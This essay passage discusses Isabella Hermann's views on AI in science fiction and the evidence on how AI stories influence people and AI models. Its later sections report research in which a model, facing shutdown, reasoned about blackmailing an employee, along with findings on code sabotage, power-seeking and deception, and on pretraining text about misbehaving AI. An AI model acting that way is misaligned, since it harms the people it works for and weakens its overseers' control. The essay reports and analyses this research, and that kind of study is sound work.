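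Hermann's main point of reference is Robinson's *The Ministry for the Future* (2020), a novel about an international agency that has to defend future generations against climate change. It has all three features, and according to Futures Garden, Hermann came across the term "anti-dystopia" in a review of it. In an interview that Hermann quotes in the 2021 essay, Robinson also called the novel "anti-dystopian", because its characters have resisted dystopia, though they have not solved their problems. Hermann rejects Fredric Jameson's alternative term, "anti-anti-utopia", because it still uses utopia as the standard.

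Because the definition is drawn from one novel, the other examples are a better test of it. They include Doctorow's *Walkaway*, Emily St. John Mandel's *Station Eleven*, whose travelling performers keep art alive after civilisation collapses, and Octavia Butler's *Parable of the Sower*. The range suggests that the category is useful for more than climate novels. But Butler's book was published in 1993, which fits poorly with Hermann's description of the anti-dystopia as a fairly new type of story.

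AI has only a small place in this work and appears in no chapter or subchapter heading. In the opening chapter, Hermann counts the digital divide and rapid technical progress among current crises, and mentions the surveillance states of the series *Black Mirror*. A later subchapter is about technological liberation. According to Futures Garden, she argues there that technology can free people if they deliberately use it for justice and community, and *Walkaway* is an example of a different society built with technology. This agrees with her view that an AI system serves whatever purposes people give it, though her earlier writing focused on the bad ones.

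The last part of the book is about behaviour in real life. Hermann calls anti-dystopian action pragmatic and empowering, and accepts that it will be full of contradictions. In the abstract of a talk, *Das Konzept der Anti-Dystopie als Narrativ für die Zukunft*, she writes that there is no reason to believe the future cannot be fairer, freer or funnier. That is a weak ground for hope, since it shows only that a better future is not ruled out. In the book she makes the better argument that resisting is always worth more than doing nothing, which holds even for someone who expects to lose.

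### A reviewer's doubts

The political scientist Arne Sönnichsen reviewed the book for the *Zeitschrift für Fantastikforschung*, a journal of research on fantastic fiction. In *Hermann, Isabella. Zukunft ohne Angst*, Sönnichsen (2026) finds it well argued and is most interested in anti-dystopias as implicit theories of social change. He writes that Robinson's novel shows readers new institutions and clashing values at work without offering a forecast or a finished solution. He connects this with the philosopher Ernst Bloch's "concrete utopia", an image of a better future based on present conditions and people's actual needs.

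He also has three objections. He finds it unclear whether the anti-dystopia is a genre, a type of narrative or mainly a way of reading, in which case Hermann has reinterpreted familiar books rather than discovered a new kind. He would have liked an explanation of how it relates to hopepunk and solarpunk, two movements for hopeful fiction. And he asks how the courage readers gain from a story would influence parliaments, public consultations or other political institutions, which Hermann discusses only in passing.

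Sönnichsen's first objection is a good one, and Hermann's own wording gives grounds for it. In 2021 she called the anti-dystopia a stance and found it in solarpunk and Afrofuturism, so works of several genres could share it. In the book she treats it as a genre of its own. Her earlier definition would answer Sönnichsen's second question and also resolve the problem with Butler's date. His third objection is the most serious for a political scientist, and it bears directly on Hermann's work since.

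### Desirable digital futures

Since March 2026 Hermann has worked in the Weizenbaum Institute's group on digitalization, sustainability and participation. There she explores how "desirable digital futures" in science-fiction literature can be a resource for a real and democratic digital transformation. The institute has not yet announced a list of novels, a method or any findings for the project.

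From 2023 to 2025, Hermann and the science-fiction author Aiki Mira hosted *Das war Morgen* ("That was tomorrow"), a podcast from the broadcaster SWR. MyPodcastData's *Das war morgen* describes it as a series of German science-fiction radio plays from the 1960s to the 1990s, which the two hosts discussed.

SCRIPTS, a Berlin research cluster, and the science-fiction bookshop Otherland held a workshop in May 2026 where 17 people imagined how AI would change society by 2036. Hermann guided the group that had to design a utopia, while one group worked on a dystopia and another on an ambivalent future, according to SCRIPTS's *No miracles, no aliens!* (2026). The only rules were to be concrete and plausible.

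Hermann (2026), in *On the Possibility of Imagining Utopias*, admits that she came to the workshop as a sceptic. In earlier workshops, positive visions had either been clichés about flying cars or relied on wishful ideas of human nature, such as the belief that well-informed people automatically make good decisions. This time the participants began with what they wanted from AI, including fairer healthcare, assistants that help citizens deal with public offices, open-source software, and a ban on business models whose algorithms divide society. Then they described a day in the life of a teenager called Kai, for whom AI stays mostly in the background.

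Before the group could picture anything good, however, it had to assume that monopolies had been broken up, the profits of technology companies socialised and a basic income introduced. The participants did not work out how anyone would achieve these large political changes. They also imagined a skate park built in record time because AI had done away with bureaucracy, which is close to the kind of technical fix Hermann distrusts.

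One participant was deeply moved and told Hermann that people can realise whatever they can imagine. She reports this warmly and does not dispute it, although it is plainly false of much science fiction. His reaction shows that inventing together for an hour can cheer somebody up, but nobody has reported whether the session changed what he or the others did afterwards.

### Guidance without prediction

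Hermann has not withdrawn her warning against reading fiction as a forecast. Silbersalz Festival's *Future Without Fear* (2025), the announcement of a lecture she gave that November, states that science fiction processes present fears and does not predict the future. SCRIPTS (2026) presented texts on the three workshop scenarios and likewise described the fiction as a way "not to predict what will happen". But she now wants such stories to inform decisions about real technology.

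Hermann's own answer is brief. She writes in the workshop essay that an inspiring vision can help guide people's actions in daily life, at work and in civic engagement. Sönnichsen says, a little more exactly, that stories about the future give orientation and not instructions. Hermann has not discussed the 2021 warning and the new project together, so any fuller reconciliation of the two is an inference from her texts.

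A guide to action needs a view of what is worth wanting as well as a forecast of what will happen, and a story can help people form that view. A school board that reads about Kai's day might learn that it wants teachers to have more time for debate. It would still have to use trials and budgets to settle whether AI tutors would give them that time. Policymakers can also learn from stories what people already hope and fear. Hermann and Christopher Coenen have studied artificial wombs in science fiction for this purpose, in the July 2026 journal issue that Mehnert and colleagues introduce. Their approach works even if every fictional womb is technically implausible.

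But a goal can't guide anyone if it is out of reach, and Hermann herself complained of visions that rest on unrealistic assumptions. By banning miracles, the workshop required its stories to be plausible, so a hopeful story has to be taken at least partly literally to be useful. Her scale allows for this, since Kai's school would be near the realistic end and Ava's escape in *Ex Machina* near the metaphorical one. But the scale provides no reason to always place frightening stories about AI at the metaphorical end. If a believable picture of a good future can guide policy, so can a believable picture of a machine that escapes control, and whether that picture is believable depends on the engineering.

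## Where others disagree, and what the evidence shows

Hermann's warning about literal readings matters in practice only if fiction affects what people think about real AI. In 2021 she wrote that such readings can mislead if AI narratives influence research, the public and regulation. Many scholars of these narratives are confident that they do, but the influence is hard to measure.

### Familiar robots and public belief

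Futures Garden's *AI and science fiction*, a chapter of a master's thesis, treats the German Informatics Society's 2019 survey as confirmation that the *Terminator* films have had a lasting effect on how people see AI. When asked which fictional AIs they knew, 76% of respondents named the Terminator, but knowing the character doesn't show that the films changed how they see AI. According to Hermann, the same machines came out on top when respondents were asked which fictional AIs were most influential. But these answers are opinions about influence, and respondents may simply have named the machines they remembered.

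The evidence about policymakers is mostly anecdotal. A committee of the British House of Lords wrote in 2018 that AI in popular culture is "light-years away" from the more mundane reality, and that non-specialists could be forgiven for picturing a humanoid robot. The committee's members plainly did not share this misconception and were guessing about the people who did. *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* (Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues, 2022) gives more direct examples. Both South Korea's Robot Ethics Charter and a charter at Chiba University in Japan refer to Asimov's laws, and the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner named itself iRobot after Asimov's book. Fiction has clearly reached people who write rules and build robots, but a reference to Asimov doesn't show that fiction changed the rules.

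An experiment would be better evidence, and researchers have recently designed some on related subjects. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), participants answered questions about AI before and after reading a packet of news features and similar material. Some packets described AI in human terms, and the researchers assigned them at random so they could trace changes in opinion to that language.

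*The As-If Machine* (2026) compares how different kinds of story affect people's views on American science funding. Some participants spent about six minutes co-writing a story about their own medical care, in which they waited 14 months for a specialist because of cuts to training grants. Others read about a girl whose cancer was cured by immunotherapy, and a third group co-wrote something without political content. The researchers measured how close the issue felt to participants and what they thought of the policy. They expected the personal story to have the larger effect.

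Neither experiment used a film about AI, but both designs could be adapted to one. In *The Science Fiction Science Method*, Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025) propose simulating future technologies and recording how people feel and behave in different versions of the future. They admit serious threats to the method's validity. An obvious difficulty is that nobody can yet compare these reactions with reactions to the real technologies.

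To test Hermann's claim, researchers could show *Ex Machina* to some viewers and an unrelated film to others, and question both groups before the film, just after it and some months later. They would also have to ask about surveillance and biased algorithms, because Hermann complains that viewers who take such films literally overlook these issues. They would still not measure the effect of growing up with such films, which may be larger than the effect of seeing one film.

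### Accurate stories or more varied ones

Cave and Dihal's case for accuracy depends on this influence. According to Heffernan's summary of their 2019 paper, they sorted the hopes and fears in 300 works of fiction and non-fiction into four categories. They argue that such works have influenced how people develop, interpret and regulate AI, and they want a more balanced discussion of what it can do.

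Jennifer Chubb, Darren Reed and Peter Cowling put more weight on variety. For *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, they interviewed 25 scholars in the summer of 2020. The scholars complained that stories about AI are too extreme. Positive ones are too optimistic or treat the technology as magic, and negative ones are about machines that surpass humanity or threaten people's jobs and safety. One interviewee pointed out that the same technology can detect movement in a drone's video feed and help read hospital scans, and wanted people to keep both uses in mind. The interviewees said the missing stories are about everyday matters such as cleaning, gardening, climate models and care for the elderly, and about what people want from AI.

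One participant called this a "story crisis", though Chubb and colleagues think the term may be too strong. They also acknowledge that they studied what insiders believe about the stories in circulation rather than the stories themselves. The interviews are therefore good evidence of what frustrates experts but weaker evidence that the public is misinformed.

Hermann's reply to Cave and Dihal, that accuracy is the task of science communication, answers a demand that every story be accurate, but it is a much weaker answer to a call for variety. A novel about a care home can be published without correcting *The Terminator*, and Hermann's own work on anti-dystopias calls for stories that are in short supply. Chubb and colleagues also want people to consider a story's genre and purpose, which would allow them to judge a blockbuster and a documentary differently, as Hermann does. They leave open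 how far science-fiction authors are responsible for public awareness of technology.

Hermann disagrees more sharply with Cave and Dihal about race. In a later paper, Cave and Dihal argued that white robots and white actors let people imagine a white utopia from which people of colour have disappeared. Hermann accepts that the pattern is worth criticising but reads it mainly as evidence about the film business. Newer series such as *Westworld* and *Humans* cast robots more diversely, which she thinks reflects progress in the industry more than it reflects technology. Both explanations could be true, since a studio's casting habits may still affect whom viewers picture when they imagine the future.

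Osawa and colleagues defend a different use of fiction. With six critics and a writer from Japan's association of science-fiction authors, they chose 115 fictional AIs, described each by nine characteristics and used statistics to group them into four types: human-like characters, intelligent machines, helpers such as vehicles and equipment, and infrastructure. The last two go beyond the human-like robots and ruling computers that Hermann found in popular films. Osawa and colleagues warn against applying ideas from fiction directly to real problems. They think researchers can instead use the classification to see which fictional machines their own work resembles and anticipate how the public may react. This is a sensible way to find misunderstandings, but they classified machines in stories and did not measure readers' reactions.

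Walton, in *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction*, poses a harder challenge to Hermann's defence of metaphor. Machine learning, the method behind most current AI, adjusts a program's numerical settings until its results fit a large body of data. Walton finds that science fiction short-story writers have largely ignored it over the past decade or so and kept asking whether machines can feel, love or rebel. Hugh Howey's story "Machine Learning", for example, is about robots who build a space elevator and move towards revolt. In Kazuo Ishiguro's *Klara and the Sun*, a scientist wants to open up the robot Klara because nobody understands how she works, although Klara explains herself throughout the book.

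Besides finding such stories inaccurate, Walton objects that treating the harms of AI as a slave revolt may lead readers to sympathise with the machine and lose sight of the people it harms, who often belong to marginalised groups. Walton compares this to living near daily massacres while storytellers ask for sympathy for the weapons. Hermann wants readers to see oppressed people in the oppressed robot, but Walton thinks even this reading can leave out what AI does to such people. The two positions are compatible if readers take the metaphor as a comment on society and look elsewhere for an account of AI.

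Heffernan is more concerned with how people read stories than with improving the stories themselves. She objects that Cave and Dihal group fiction with non-fiction and so lose the difference between them. In her view, when people take fiction literally, it becomes a myth that serves an elite. She notes that Butler himself, in the preface to the second edition of *Erewhon*, called the novel's argument about evolving machines an example of "specious misuse of analogy". She also reinterprets Karel Čapek's 1921 play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot", as an attack on the idea that faster and cheaper production is progress.

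Part of this dispute is about what art is for, and data can't settle that. But both sides also want the public to understand AI, and researchers could compare their proposals for achieving that. One group of participants would watch realistic stories about AI, another would learn to read the usual stories as metaphors, and both would then answer questions about what current systems do.

### Autonomous AI as a distraction

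Heffernan regards the fear of rogue machines as a psychological displacement by people in the AI industry who cannot face the social and environmental damage their industry does. Hermann does not make this diagnosis, but she reaches a similar ranking of risks by arguing that machines have no intentions and that AI systems follow human interests.

Those who fear autonomous AI describe dangers that do not require a conscious machine. The Center for AI Safety, the organisation behind the 2023 statement on extinction, warns that AI systems could pursue flawed objectives, drift from their original goals, seek power, resist shutdown and deceive people. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, said that an AI with a goal different from ours might be able to conceal it. Heffernan quotes both warnings in order to reject them.

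"Intention" can mean a conscious wish, or it can mean that a system selects actions for their likely results. A chess program has no conscious wish to win, but it will sacrifice its queen if this leads to checkmate. Hermann may therefore be right about consciousness but overlook the behaviour that worries people like Hendrycks.

Researchers can study this behaviour without settling whether machines are conscious. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic put language models from several companies into simulated workplaces, where they could act on their own. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) quotes from one such test, in which a model with the goal of serving American interests learned that an employee called Kyle was going to shut it down. It had also read emails about his affair. The model wrote that it could not serve those interests if it was shut down, and that the most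 effective response was to use the affair against him. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four further kinds of failure in leading models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

The blackmail tests do not show how often models would behave like this in ordinary use, because researchers invented Kyle and designed the situation to elicit blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues think that Anthropic's model Claude took the prompt for the start of a dramatic story and acted as an AI in such a story would. This explanation is close to Hermann's view of fictional AI, except that a model with access to a real mailbox could send the threat. A finding in Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* complicates the explanation, because the model misbehaved more when it stated that the situation was real than when it stated that it was in a test.

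Hermann could correctly reply that people trained the model, wrote its goal and gave it the emails. She could also accept Anthropic's conclusion, which urges caution about letting current models handle sensitive information with little human oversight. But no person in the scenario wanted blackmail, so it is too simple to say that the system followed human interests. People can also worry about autonomous behaviour without the "sociotechnical blindness" that concerns Hermann, because they can still hold a company responsible for a system whose actions nobody there intended.

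The harms Hermann lists remain serious. Predictive policing and Amazon's recruiting tool raised problems of discrimination even though neither system resisted human control, and better control of autonomous agents would not have removed the bias from the data these systems used. Calling the risk of machines resisting control a "distraction", however, implies that concern about it reduces concern about harms such as discrimination.

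Heffernan supports this partly with evidence about funding. She writes that technology billionaires, among them Elon Musk and Peter Thiel, helped to fund institutes that study existential risk, while investors put billions into AI instead of proven climate technologies such as heat pumps and public transport. The donations help to explain how existential risk came to public notice, but they don't show that other risks lost attention as a result. A reader alarmed by a blackmailing model might well become more curious about what else companies do with AI. Researchers can test this by giving some people warnings about extinction and others neutral texts, then asking both groups about discrimination and surveillance. To study institutions, they could compare how much time and money the institutions gave each risk before and after the 2023 statement.

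### Stories as training data

In 2021 Hermann considered how stories about AI might influence people, but not how they might influence AI. A language model learns by predicting huge amounts of text, some of it about AI. If that text mostly portrays AI as treacherous, a model playing an AI assistant may draw on the portrayal. Researchers call this "self-fulfilling misalignment", misalignment being behaviour that conflicts with what people want from the system.

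Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in a controlled experiment in *Alignment Pretraining*. They compared four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which differed mainly in what their training text contained about AI. One learned from ordinary web text, and another from web text with most discussion of AI filtered out, including passages on characters such as HAL 9000. The other two learned from ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents, in which AI systems behaved badly for one model and well for the other. The artificial documents imitated forms including research papers, news reports, science fiction and film summaries.

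The researchers then gave each model thousands of situations with two possible actions. In one, the model had to design its successor and could make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The researchers had written artificial documents covering situations like those in the first set of questions, but none for the second set.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, first set | Misaligned choices, second set |
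|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents on badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents on well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect that carried over to the second set. The bad examples had a small effect, and only on the first set. But when Tice and colleagues added the bad examples only at the end of this training, the rates of misaligned action rose to 74% and 68%. After further training to make the models helpful and safe, the model that had seen bad examples throughout chose the misaligned action less often than the ordinary model did, 27% against 35% on the first set. This may be because a model that has learned to recognise bad behaviour is easier to train out of it.

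The experiment is better evidence about the effect of writing on AI in general than about fiction, because the filter removed factual discussion along with stories. In a separate test, Tice and colleagues added thousands of public-domain stories rewritten to include a kind AI, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. The stories worked much less well than the documents about specific dilemmas. The researchers suggest that much of the text in novels is plot and scenery, and that small models may not be able to apply a lesson from a river journey to a decision about shutdown.

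Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic had more success with stories. They write that Claude "most likely" learned what to expect of AI from science fiction. They trained models on stories about admirable AIs and on documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's account of the character it wants Claude to have. Blackmail in the tests fell from 65% to 19%. Adding about 12,000 stories to the documents reduced blackmail and similar misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3, although the stories were not about blackmail. Many of the stories described the AI's reasons and inner life, but the researchers are unsure whether this is why they helped.

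Improving a model with good stories does not prove that bad ones spoiled it, just as a drug can relieve a headache that was not caused by a lack of the drug. Anthropic's public explanation also covered more than science fiction. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Traces Claude’s ‘Blackmail’ Behavior to Online AI Narratives* quotes the company blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Such text could include news reports and warnings from AI safety researchers.

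Other results suggest that the influence of such text can be fragile. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about an invented shipping business whose dispatchers follow a charter of rules. One of their larger models followed the charter 90% of the time when it conflicted with profit. After the researchers changed 2% of the later training examples to favour profit, the model followed it 13% of the time, but still endorsed it in conversation about as often as before. Baines and colleagues tested rules rather than stories. Kutasov and colleagues found that their own improvements survived later training, so the effect may depend on what that training rewards.

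A cleaner test of fiction's effect would remove only the stories about AI, keep the factual texts, and examine large models after all their training. If the stories did affect models, Hermann's distinction between literal and metaphorical readings would offer little protection, because a robot revolt that stands for a slave revolt still describes robots revolting. But this would not be a reason to make novelists responsible for accuracy, since Tice and colleagues achieved far more by adding good examples than by removing text about AI, and the developers who choose the training text can add such examples themselves.
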